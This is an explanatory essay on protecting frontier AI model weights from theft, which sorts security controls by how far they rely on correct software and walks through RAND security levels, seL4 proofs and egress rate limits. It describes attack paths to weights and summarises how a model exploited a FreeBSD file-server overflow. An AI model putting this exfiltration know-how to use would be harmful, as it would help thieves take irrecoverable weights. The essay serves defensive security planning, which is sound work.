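# Sorting model-weight protections by how far they depend on correct software

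## Model weights, the systems that hold them and the attackers in question

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. A developer starts with a network whose numbers are nearly random, runs an enormous amount of text and other data through it, and gradually adjusts the numbers until the network does useful work. Training produces a set of files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer.

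Developers protect the weights of their most capable models with many controls, which are measures meant to stop, limit or reveal theft. Examples include passwords, encryption, access rules, traffic alarms, guards and concrete walls. Security plans usually group controls by subject, such as network, physical and personnel security. Controls can also be grouped by what enforces them, whether that is physics, fixed circuits, people following a rule, or software working as intended. This second grouping matters most against an attacker who can take over the software.

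### What a thief gets

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bytes each one occupies. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, a common format, takes up two terabytes. Rounding each number to a single byte halves that, usually with some loss of quality, which a thief may accept. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study whose terms much of the field now uses, notes that frontier models do reach terabytes. It counts their size as an advantage for the defender, since a large file is easier to watch and harder to copy unnoticed. This holds for theft over a network, but much less for theft by someone who can carry out a drive, because two terabytes fit on a solid-state drive smaller than a deck of cards.

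Other secrets are smaller and more scattered than weights. An engineer can memorize the architecture, which is the layout of the network before training, and take it to another company. Training techniques are even harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and memories, whereas a developer can gather its weights on a few secured servers. Weights are therefore the asset that physical barriers and hardware have the best chance of protecting.

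Weights are also the asset that gives a thief the most for the least further effort. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with the finished weights needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND puts the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). These are 2024 prices for 2024 models, but theft is attractive because running a model costs far less than training one.

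Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. A company can change a stolen password or cancel a stolen card because both depend on a system it still runs, but a copy of the weights works without the developer's systems. The developer's usage monitoring, account bans and outer safety filters run on its own servers, so they do not apply to the stolen copy. Training a better model does not disable the old one either. RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that ranked among the best of their day. It cites the leaks of Meta's language model in March 2023 and of a model from the French developer Mistral in January 2024.

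### The path from disk to chip

Most weights sit in data centers. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said that some have also sat on researchers' laptops, but expected that practice to shrink. Within a data center, the files are normally stored encrypted on storage servers. When a developer puts a model into service, a program on a host (a server with ordinary processors) fetches the files over the internal network into the host's main memory. From there they go into the memory of the accelerators, the specialized chips that do the model's arithmetic. If each accelerator has 100 gigabytes of memory, a two-terabyte model needs at least twenty of them. The weights are then split across a group of chips, often in several machines, and the chips exchange intermediate results over their own fast network. The weights stay in the accelerators' memory for as long as the model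 is answering requests.

Code runs at each of these stages. Some of it is firmware, which is stored in a device and runs its chips at a level below the operating system. The table lists the layers of code on an ordinary machine without special hardware protection.

| Layer | What it does | Its reach over the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Loads the weights and runs the model | Holds the weights in its own memory |
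| Operating system | Shares memory and devices among programs | Can read the memory of any program on the machine |
| Hypervisor | Splits one physical machine into several virtual ones | Can read the memory of every virtual machine |
| Driver | Carries data and commands to the accelerator | Handles the weights on their way into the chip |
| Storage and network-device software | Runs the file servers and switches | Can copy or redirect whatever passes through |
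| Identity, key and monitoring systems | Grant access, release decryption keys, keep logs | Can give a key to the wrong party and lose the record |
| Boot firmware | Starts the machine before the operating system loads | Can alter the operating system as it loads |
| Management controller | A small separate computer on the server's board, for remote administration | Can restart the host, start it from other media and often replace its firmware |
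| Drive, network-card and switch firmware | Runs the devices that store and move data | Can copy traffic; some network cards can read host memory directly |
| Accelerator firmware | Starts the accelerator and manages its work | Operates beside the decrypted weights |

Outsiders tend to overlook the management controller, which has its own processor and network connection and keeps running when the main machine is off. Reinstalling the operating system therefore leaves it untouched. The network between accelerators is another weak point because, as FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* observes, it has no firewalls or similar points where a defender can inspect and block traffic, as corporate networks do. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, traces the design of AI data centers to high-performance computing, and that field's long-standing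 priority on speed between machines is part of the reason these points are missing.

The table also understates the amount of code, because each row may stand for many programs from many suppliers. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading AI laboratories can have codebases of up to billions of lines.

### Why the weights have to be decrypted

Encryption largely protects weights in storage or in transit, even from someone who controls the switch or the disk, because the files are unreadable without a key. That protection ends when the weights are used. As elsiejang1 explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a computer must decrypt data to work on it, and the readable version then sits in memory that several layers of software can reach.

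Weights must be decrypted for use because a model produces its output by multiplying inputs by weights, billions of times over. If a weight is 0.5 and the input is 4, the chip must compute 2. If the weight is encrypted, the chip instead holds an unrelated number, say 7,319, and multiplying that by 4 gives a useless result. Anthropic and the security company Irregular state in a white paper on confidential inference that the operations need direct access to the values of the inputs and the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on numbers that stay encrypted, but it is far too slow for everyday service with models of this size.

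Hardware can limit which software can access the readable copy of the weights. A trusted execution environment is a region of a chip whose memory the hardware makes inaccessible to the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor. NVIDIA has published a design based on this principle, intended to let a developer keep exclusive control of its weights on a customer's premises. The readable copy still exists inside the protected region, so its security depends on how well the circuits block access from outside.

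The decryption key also needs protection. Ordinarily, a key-management system releases it to any host that presents the right credentials. An attacker who has taken over an authorized host can use that host's credentials to obtain the key, so protecting encrypted weights also requires protecting the machines allowed to decrypt them.

### Five levels of attacker

Attackers differ in how much of a system they can take over. RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each one. A system at a given level can likely thwart the matching class and those below it.

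| Level | Operations it should thwart | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists; mass attacks with no chosen target |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Skilled individuals; capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | State hacking of a kind the top nations can mount over 100 times a year |
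| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions (OC5) | A major state's concentrated effort against one target |

RAND's top class of attacker covers operations with up to roughly the capability of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion for a single operation. These attackers also use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades, and they are skilled in human intelligence and physical operations as well as hacking. RAND's catalog of 38 ways to steal weights includes wiretaps, bribery, extortion and armed break-in alongside software flaws, so a bribed technician may still get past a control that no software attack can defeat.

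The levels are based on expert judgment, which is weakest for the most capable attackers. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and combined their estimates into what it describes as a conceptual center of mass. The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers (OC1 to OC3). They disagreed more about OC4 and OC5, particularly about side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's stray signals, and about how many zero-days (software flaws that no defender yet knows about) states hold. Much of the evidence on these two levels is secret. RAND suspects that its estimates are too low, because many interviewees with national security experience said that the vast majority of the top-end attacks they knew of had never become public.

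A security level also leaves open how a system meets it, so the label "SL4" alone doesn't show how much of the protection depends on correct software. RAND's benchmark for SL4 lists both a hardware-enforced cap on the rate of output and an alert system that watches the monitoring logs. A hostile operating system can feed false entries to the alert system, but the cap keeps working if its circuits really are separate.

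### Where the leading developers stood in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The rating applies to the companies and not to any particular model, as *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House's National Security Council, has examined how both companies handle security and told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

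Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair complaint about the precision of the scores, because much of what separates level 2 from level 3, such as who may access the weights and through which interface, is invisible from outside. But it hardly casts doubt on the exposure to top state attackers, which Anthropic conceded in its own risk report of August 2026. Faisal reports that the company described sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of new zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards on models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond, and added that no frontier developer meets the higher bar. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an earlier commentary from 2026, had likewise put frontier companies at about SL3.

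Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes how the companies are recruiting from the intelligence services to counter spying. Rosen thinks they need measures more disruptive than hiring. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, lists these as isolation from external networks, stronger supply-chain controls and tighter limits on employees' access, all of which could slow model development.

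On level 5, Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. However, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argues that developers could build level-5 sites today for the narrower purpose of running finished models, using proven technology, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. These concessions all limit what software can do or who can change it.

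An attacker of the top class may not need to control every layer in the first table, but a defender can rarely tell which ones it already controls, so it is safer to assume all of them. Under that assumption, a login check protects nothing, because the attacker controls the operating system that enforces it, while a concrete wall works as well as before. Most controls are harder to classify than these two, and a defender has to ask whether each would still protect the weights if the attacker controlled all of that software.

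## Deciding how much software to treat as hostile

Anyone sorting controls must first decide how much of the software to assume the attacker controls. The hostile-software assumption is a severe one, under which the attacker runs any code they like in every software layer of every host and network device. Its two versions differ in how they treat firmware.

### The host-software case and the firmware case

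In the host-software case, the attacker controls everything above the firmware, but the firmware still runs its maker's code. In the firmware case, the attacker also controls all firmware that can be updated.

| What the attacker controls | Host-software case | Firmware case |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, operating systems, hypervisors and drivers | Yes | Yes |
| Network-device software, identity and monitoring systems | Yes | Yes |
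| Updatable firmware in servers, management controllers, drives, network cards, switches and accelerators | No | Yes |
| Circuits, and code that the manufacturer fixed permanently in a chip | No | No |
| Physical presence, recruited staff, altered chips | No | No |

Many servers, for example, check a digital signature on the operating system before they start it. If an attacker can compromise the host software but not the firmware, the firmware still performs the check correctly. The check adds little protection, though, because the attacker can take over the approved operating system once it is running. If the attacker can compromise the firmware, the check may be faked unless it begins in code that no update can change.

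Both cases cover all machines at once, including those that monitor the others, so a second server that scans the first one's logs for signs of theft adds no protection in either case.

In the last row of the table, the attacker cannot open a cabinet, pay a technician to carry out a drive, or tamper with a processor at the factory. RAND's strongest attackers can do all of these things, so a control that works even when software is assumed hostile still needs separate tests against those attackers. Excluding these abilities makes it clear that if a control fails, software is the reason.

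The attacker also cannot break sound cryptography in either case, so an encrypted file stays unreadable as long as its key never enters a machine that the attacker controls.

### Evidence that attackers could get this far

The most detailed public evidence concerns Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested it. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, asked the model in a short prompt to find a security flaw, and let it read the code and experiment. To spread the search, they had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, then assigned separate copies to the most promising files. The model found and exploited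 zero-days in every major operating system and web browser using this simple setup and similar ones for closed-source programs.

The results cover most of the layers between an attacker and a set of weights, though the model got further in some than in others.

| Target | What the model found | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, attacked over the network | A 17-year-old flaw in the file server | Complete control without logging in |
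| Linux, attacked over the network | Several memory errors | No working attack |
| Linux, attacked from an ordinary account | Flaws that it chained in twos, threes and fours | Complete control, in nearly a dozen examples |
| Software that runs virtual machines | A way for one virtual machine to write into the host's memory | Could crash the host, but no takeover |
| Smartphone firmware | Several flaws | Complete control of the phone |
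| Widely used encryption libraries | Errors in how the code carries out sound methods | Flaws that would allow forged certificates or decrypted traffic |

The FreeBSD flaw shows that a small error can be enough to give an attacker full control of a machine. FreeBSD is an operating system that often runs on servers, and the flaw was in its code for sharing files over a network. That code copied data from an incoming message into a 96-byte space but accepted up to 400 bytes. The extra 304 bytes overwrote neighboring memory, and the model used them to make the operating system's own instructions add the attacker's key to the list of keys that may log in with full control. Model weights are also stored on file servers, although nothing suggests that developers use FreeBSD's file server for theirs.

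Linux held up better against remote attacks. Several thousand scans turned up flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but its layered defenses kept the model from turning any of them into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues separate defenses that make an attack tedious from those that impose a hard barrier, and they expect the tedious kind to weaken because a model can do the work quickly. They count the random placement of the kernel (the core of the operating system) in memory as a hard barrier, since it keeps an attacker from knowing where to write. Yet in their own examples the model used one flaw to learn the location and another to write there, so a barrier made of software still depends on the surrounding software being correct.

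These abilities also arrived quickly. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, an outer layer of protection, so real browsers are harder to attack than the version tested.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay from the same month, objects that Anthropic published its successes without the rate of false alarms. The objection is a good one for logic errors, such as a login page that admits the wrong people, because Carlini and colleagues concede that they have no near-perfect way to check those reports. It is weaker for the takeovers, because an attack that seizes the machine proves that the flaw is real. The essay also expects the model to do worst on unusual software, such as industrial control systems and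 older embedded devices, unless the attacker has expertise in the field. A state trying to steal a frontier model's weights would have that expertise. The essay also reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, which makes Mythos Preview less special and the threat more widespread.

### What the 2026 counts add

The number of publicly recorded software flaws rose steeply over the same year. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the 2026 count passed 100,000 by mid-November, and *Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert* (Jørgenrud, 2026) puts that at more than double the 2025 figure. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, *Google*, 2026).

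Microsoft's monthly fixes show the change at a single supplier. Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026) lists 219 flaws. Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) gives 570 for July, 400 for August and 974 for September. Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that the October total was more than 1,400, which Microsoft credits to language models. That month's total exceeded the 1,261 for all of 2020, until then the company's record for a full year.

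These numbers are a poor measure of danger. Many of the flaws were years old when people found them, so the counts mainly reflect how many errors ordinary software already contained, and each fix removes one. Criminals and spies also appear to use only a small share of the flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, cites a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck who thinks AI has so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them. Google knew of 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

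For protecting weights, though, the average flaw matters less than the worst one. Suppose 100 programs can each reach the weights, and each has a 99 percent chance of containing no flaw the attacker can use. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 have no such flaw is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Counts of exploited flaws also leave out attacks that never become public.

Systems remain exposed after a flaw becomes public until the operator installs the patch. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to faster use of public flaws than to an increase in new zero-days. AI has made these attacks easier to write. When Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws, it chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. One attack took half a day and cost less than $1,000. An operator who delays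 an update for a few weeks to avoid interrupting a training run may therefore give an attacker enough time to exploit the flaw.

### The senator's account of the classified systems

At a hearing on June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

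Later that month, a US official speaking anonymously gave the Associated Press a better account. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together and that the model had identified certain flaws within hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

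The official's version supports only the claim that flaws were found in the systems, which is far short of breaking into them. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later regretted leaving out caveats. In Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Joshi warns against reading the remark literally, since the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". The agencies were also probing their own networks, so the result is little evidence of how an outsider would reach them.

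In a letter opposing restrictions on Anthropic's models, more than 100 security experts and company leaders called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and weaponizing flaws but "not uniquely good". Like Aisle's results, their assessment is a reason to worry about more attackers. The episode as a whole is weak evidence for the hostile-software assumption, and the published exploits are much stronger evidence.

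### The argument that the assumption is too strong

The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. A developer can use the same models to search its own code for flaws before an attacker does, and it usually has access to the source code, the design documents and the people who wrote them. One fix protects every machine that receives it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the end, as they did with fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program huge amounts of random input to make it crash. Fuzzers are now a standard part of defense, though people once worried that they would mainly help attackers.

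A program may also have few enough flaws that a developer can remove them all. If the developer freezes a small program, then repeatedly searches it with the best models and fixes the flaws they find, the flaws should eventually run out. Later attackers would then find none, however good their tools. This argument is strongest for a site that does one narrow job with fixed software, such as the inference sites RAND proposed, and weakest for a research cluster where engineers change the code every day.

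It is hard to know when every flaw in a piece of software has been found. Mythos Preview found a flaw that reviewers had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for security, though the flaw only lets an attacker crash the machine. A search may find nothing only because the tools were too weak, and next year's attackers will have better ones. Fixes also lag behind discoveries. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws it had found.

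Mathematical proof can resolve uncertainty about whether software is correct, because it can rule out whole classes of error at once, including errors nobody has thought to look for.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, or operating-system core cut down to the functions that everything else needs. It divides memory among programs, passes messages between them and enforces limits on what each program may use. A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed the main proof in 2009.

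The team first wrote an exact mathematical description of what the kernel should do. They then proved that the kernel's C code, about 8,700 lines, always conforms to that description, whatever the programs running on it request. A proof-checking program verified each step. The proof rules out errors like the FreeBSD overflow in the code it covers, because writing past the end of a buffer would violate the description. Later proofs showed that a kernel conforming to the description prevents programs from reading or changing data they have no right to. For some processors, researchers also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C, so the result does not depend on the compiler being correct.

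All of this rests on premises that the proof takes for granted.

The hardware has to behave as its manual describes. If a processor leaks one program's data to another through small differences in timing, the standard proofs do not cover the leak, because their model of the machine omits timing. A device that can write directly to memory can also bypass the kernel, unless other hardware restricts the device's access and the system uses that hardware correctly.

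The main proof also begins after the kernel has started. It assumes that the start-up code and some short stretches of low-level code that deal directly with the processor are correct. The assumption about start-up code separates the two cases. In the host-software case, trustworthy firmware can load the kernel that the team proved correct, but in the firmware case, hostile firmware can load an altered kernel that the proof doesn't cover.

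seL4's protection also depends on how it is configured. The kernel enforces whatever access rights its users set, so if they give a network program the right to read the memory that holds the weights, seL4 will correctly allow it. The proofs also cover only particular processors and settings, and the original ones assume a single processor core. If a developer turns on a feature outside the proofs, the kernel is still well made, but the proofs no longer apply to it.

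Finally, the proof of a kernel does not cover the programs that run on it, including the one that holds the readable weights. The seL4 kernel could keep a hostile program elsewhere on the machine from reaching that program's memory, and keep the program with the weights off the network. Those protections are valuable, but they are much less than a secure server requires.

### How far AI can extend proofs

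Proofs have remained rare because they take so much labor. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools, or about 435 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, 30 million lines of code, fewer than the Linux kernel contains, would take about 69,000 person-years. AI could reduce the labor required, and proofs are unusually well suited to it because the checker rejects a bad proof no matter who or what wrote it.

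In 2025, language models had promising but uneven results at proving software correct. Qin and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Verify System Software?*, tested general-purpose models on theorems from FSCQ, a file system that people had already proved correct, and the models proved more than a third of them. Bursuc and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave models exact descriptions of what programs should do and asked for both the code and the proof. Success rates were 27 percent in Lean, 44 percent in Verus, which checks programs in the systems language Rust, and 82 percent in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs. Most of these tasks were far smaller than a kernel. But bug-finding improved greatly between two Anthropic models released within months of each other, so the 2025 scores are probably a low estimate of what models could prove by late 2026.

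Even when proofs are easier to produce, somebody still has to read the description and understand what it leaves out, because a checker cannot decide whether the description matches what people want. A model that has trouble proving a strong property may propose a weaker one that sounds similar, and the checker will accept the proof.

### When to give a verified component credit

A verified component deserves credit for a particular control if it meets four conditions:

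1. The proof covers the property that the control needs. A proof that a program never crashes, for instance, does not show that it keeps a secret.
2. It covers the version, processor and settings in use.
3. Something outside the attacker's control establishes that the proved code is what the machine is running. In the firmware case, this has to start in circuits or in code that nobody can change.
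4. No unproved component can go around it, whether from a lower layer or through a device with direct access to memory.

It is best to sort every control first without this credit, then again with it and a list of the premises. The difference between the two results shows how much protection the proof adds. Sorting only once, with the credit, would hide the dependence on software that the sorting is meant to expose.

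A person sorting protections can use this strict test without believing that attackers will take over everything. Engineers calculate whether a bridge would stand with one cable missing to learn which parts carry the load, even if they don't expect the cable to snap. Assuming that software is hostile similarly shows which parts a security design depends on.

Sorting protections by how far they depend on correct software is particularly good at exposing controls that fail together. Suppose a design puts three checks between an attacker and the weights, and the attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting past each one. If the checks are independent, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three run on the same operating system and the 10 percent is the chance of taking over that system, the chance is one in ten. A list of controls grouped by subject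 would look the same in both cases.

The assumption does harm if developers use it to decide which controls to have. Most would-be thieves are far weaker than a major state, and updates, access rules and alarms stop many of them. A developer that abandoned those controls because they fail the strict test would be paying for physical protection while leaving its systems open to simple remote attacks. Controls that fail the test should stay in place, but a plan to withstand the strongest attackers should not depend on them.

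Whether to treat only host software as hostile, or firmware as well, depends mainly on what the developer can establish about its firmware. It is sensible to start by assuming that the host software is hostile, which already rules out most ordinary controls. The developer should also treat a device's firmware as hostile if hostile software could install new firmware on it, or if a supplier can send updates that the developer can't inspect. In many data centers, nearly every device in the rack meets at least one of these conditions.

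## How to sort a control, step by step

Sorting a control under the hostile-software assumption takes six steps, illustrated here with a server-room door that opens when someone holds an authorized badge to a reader.

1. Write the control's claim in the form "this cannot happen, because of that". For the door, the claim might be "people without an authorized badge cannot enter the room, because the door stays locked". A label such as "physical access control" gives a sorter nothing to test. If a control makes several claims, each one needs its own line.
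2. Name the thing that enforces the claim. A steel bolt holds the door shut, but a small computer, the door controller, moves the bolt. The claim is about who gets in, so the controller enforces it.
3. Ask who or what can change its setting, and by what path. The setting here is the list of authorized badges. Staff in a security office edit the list with a program on the company network, so hostile software on that network can add a badge.
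4. Ask what information the control acts on, and who could falsify it. If some badges work only in office hours, the controller needs to know the time. An attacker who controls the company's time server can make midnight look like noon. A guard who watches the door on a screen also depends on information that software can change.
5. Ask what happens when the control fails or loses power. Many electronic locks release in a power cut so that people can escape a fire. If a computer manages the building's power, an attacker can cause the cut.
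6. Assign the control to a group and give it a verdict for each of the two cases. The door is software-dependent and fails in the host-software case, and therefore in the firmware case too.

Neither case puts an attacker in the corridor outside the room, but the door still fails because software alone can unlock it for anyone there.

There are four groups to choose from.

| Group | What enforces the claim | Example |
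|---|---|---|
| Physics-enforced | Distance, material, signal strength or channel capacity, whatever any code does | A concrete wall |
| Hardware-enforced | Fixed circuits that refuse an operation, whatever the host's software asks | A memory chip that accepts data once and can never be rewritten |
| Procedure-enforced | People following a rule | A guard who searches everyone leaving |
| Software-dependent | Code that the attacker may control | A login check |

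The possible verdicts are "holds", "holds in part", "fails" and "cannot be judged from what is published". A control holds in part if a weaker version of its claim is still true, for example if it delays a theft that it should have prevented. The last verdict applies when the public description is too incomplete to answer one of the questions, for example because it omits how a device receives updates.

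### Controls with mixed parts

Most real controls combine parts from several groups. A claim about such a control is only as independent of software as the most software-dependent part it relies on. The door's bolt and frame are steel, but the claim about the door also relies on the controller, so it is software-dependent.

To find out whether a claim depends on a part, imagine that an attacker controls the part and check whether the claim still holds. The claim that a door stays locked depends on the door controller, because an attacker who controls it can open the door. It doesn't depend on the camera above the door, because an attacker can't move the bolt by controlling the camera.

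A narrower claim can sometimes keep the value of a control's stronger parts. "Nobody can cut through this wall with hand tools in under half an hour" depends only on the wall, and it holds in both cases. The sorter should list it separately from the claim about badges. Otherwise, readers could overlook a useful wall because of the verdict on the controller, or overrate a weak lock because the wall is strong.

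The rule also applies inside a computer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force, points out that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a trusted execution environment in the host's main processor. The sorter therefore has to take the main processor's protections through the same six steps before calling the accelerator's isolation hardware-enforced.

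The rule for mixed controls covers parts that must all work for a single claim to be true, so it doesn't apply to separate barriers. Suppose a second door, with an ordinary mechanical lock, stands behind the computer-controlled one. An intruder has to get past both, and hostile software that opens the first door still leaves the second one locked. It would be a mistake to mark down the mechanical lock because the first door depends on software.

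### One rate limit, built four ways

A limit on egress (data leaving a protected system) shows why the steps matter more than a control's name. Suppose a developer wants to be able to claim that "no more than one megabit per second can leave the weight enclave, because of the rate limit". The weight enclave is the isolated part of a network that holds and runs the weights. The limit is meant to make copying a very large file take too long to be worthwhile. Engineers could build this limit in at least four ways.

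The cheapest version is a program on the host. An operating system can hold outgoing data in a queue and release it at a chosen pace. An attacker who controls the operating system can defeat this control by either raising the pace or sending data around the queue.

A data limit set on a network switch also fails in both cases, even though circuits inside the switch enforce it by counting the passing data and discarding any excess. The circuits read the limit from a memory cell that the switch's operating system writes, and the attacker controls network-device software even in the host-software case. If the attacker changes the limit from 1 megabit to 10,000, the circuits will enforce the new limit.

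The third version uses a programmable logic chip, which takes its circuit layout from a configuration file. Engineers can configure the chip to count outgoing bits and block any beyond the limit, with no operating system and no setting that can be changed over the network. In the host-software case, the limit holds as long as no host can load a new file. In the firmware case, it fails because the file counts as firmware and the attacker can replace it.

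Some logic chips avoid this problem because they accept a layout only once, through permanent changes to their internal connections. A limit on such a chip holds in both cases. Other chips accept a new layout only through a connector on the circuit board. These still count as updatable under the strict definition, but the sorter should note that changing them requires going to the machine. The question about power also applies here, because many logic chips lose their layout when switched off and reload it from a separate memory chip. Anyone who can write to that memory chip controls the limit after the next restart.

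The fourth version is a link that cannot go faster. For example, data might cross the boundary as flashes of light between a diode and a sensor that takes about a microsecond to respond. No command can make the sensor quicker, so the limit holds in both cases. An attacker who controls the sending machine could vary the brightness to fit several bits into each flash, so the developer has to calculate the limit as the most the link could carry under any encoding.

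| How engineers build it | What sets the limit | Group | Host-software case | Firmware case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program on the host | A number in the operating system | Software-dependent | Fails | Fails |
| Switch setting | A number that the switch's software writes | Software-dependent | Fails | Fails |
| Programmable logic chip | A configuration file | Hardware-enforced only if the layout is permanent | Holds if no host can load a new file | Fails unless the layout is permanent |
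| Link that cannot go faster | The response time of the parts | Physics-enforced | Holds | Holds |

All four versions also need the data to have no other way out. A slow link next to an ordinary network cable limits nothing.

A security plan could call any of these a "rate limit", and even careful documents can be ambiguous. Within a few sentences, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues uses both "physical bandwidth limitation" and "hardware-enforced rate limiting" for the same control. The first phrase best fits the slow link, while the second fits the logic chip and, more loosely, the switch. The draft is clear that the control should be a hard cap that works even if every other defense against theft fails. A developer following it should therefore ask suppliers what sets the limit and what can change it.

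### Where the questions come from

The questions about changing a control and going around it are more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's work on how to do this safely. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run programs that took over the operating system.

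The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with it, that every attempt go through it, and that it be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

The report applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. A circuit in the machine kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write to a disk, and most of the operating system ran with the circuit's check suspended, so the check didn't cover every attempt to access memory. Counting the whole operating system as part of the mechanism didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely.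 Under the rule for mixed controls, the machine's memory protection would be software-dependent, even though it relied on a circuit.

Anderson also warned against relying on break-in tests, which have the same weakness as searches for flaws. If a "tiger team" of hired attackers fails to get in, the system's security is still unknown. No known team had failed by then.

In the 1980s, the US Defense Department's criteria for rating computer systems defined the trusted computing base as all the hardware, firmware and software that protection depends on. Anything outside the base could misbehave without breaking the protection, and a larger base made it harder to be confident in the system. The second step of the sorting procedure, together with the rule for mixed controls, amounts to finding the trusted computing base of a single claim.

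The hostile-software assumption goes further than either of these ideas. A reference monitor can be software, as long as it is small and correct, and Anderson's version assumed working hardware, reliable identification of users and adequate physical security. The early designers wanted software that people could trust, while a sorter asks what protection would remain if no software were trustworthy.

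NIST's standard catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, has separate entries for separation enforced by hardware and by software, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-49* and CSF Tools' *SC-50*. According to the hardware entry, hardware enforcement provides "greater strength of mechanism". NIST includes neither entry in its low, moderate or high baseline, the sets of controls it recommends as starting points, so an organization could meet the highest baseline without asking which kind of enforcement it has. In its guidance on a related control, found in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-46*, NIST also tells organizations that enforce a policy in software to avoid creating a path that bypasses the enforcement.

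### Safeguards in chemical plants

Chemical engineers have come closest to the full procedure. *Security process hazard analysis review* (Marszal, 2016) describes a method that starts from a plant's existing list of possible accidents and the safeguards against each one. For every accident, the reviewers ask whether someone who had taken over the control system could start it and, if so, whether that person could also defeat every safeguard. They take the accident off the list if there is at least one safeguard the attacker cannot defeat.

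One of Marszal's examples is a reactor that removes impurities by combining them with hydrogen, which gives off heat. The plant feeds in cool hydrogen between stages to keep the temperature down. If an attacker closes the valve that supplies it, the rising temperature speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat, until the vessel melts and its contents escape. The plant guards against this with an automatic shutdown and two alarms that prompt an operator to act.

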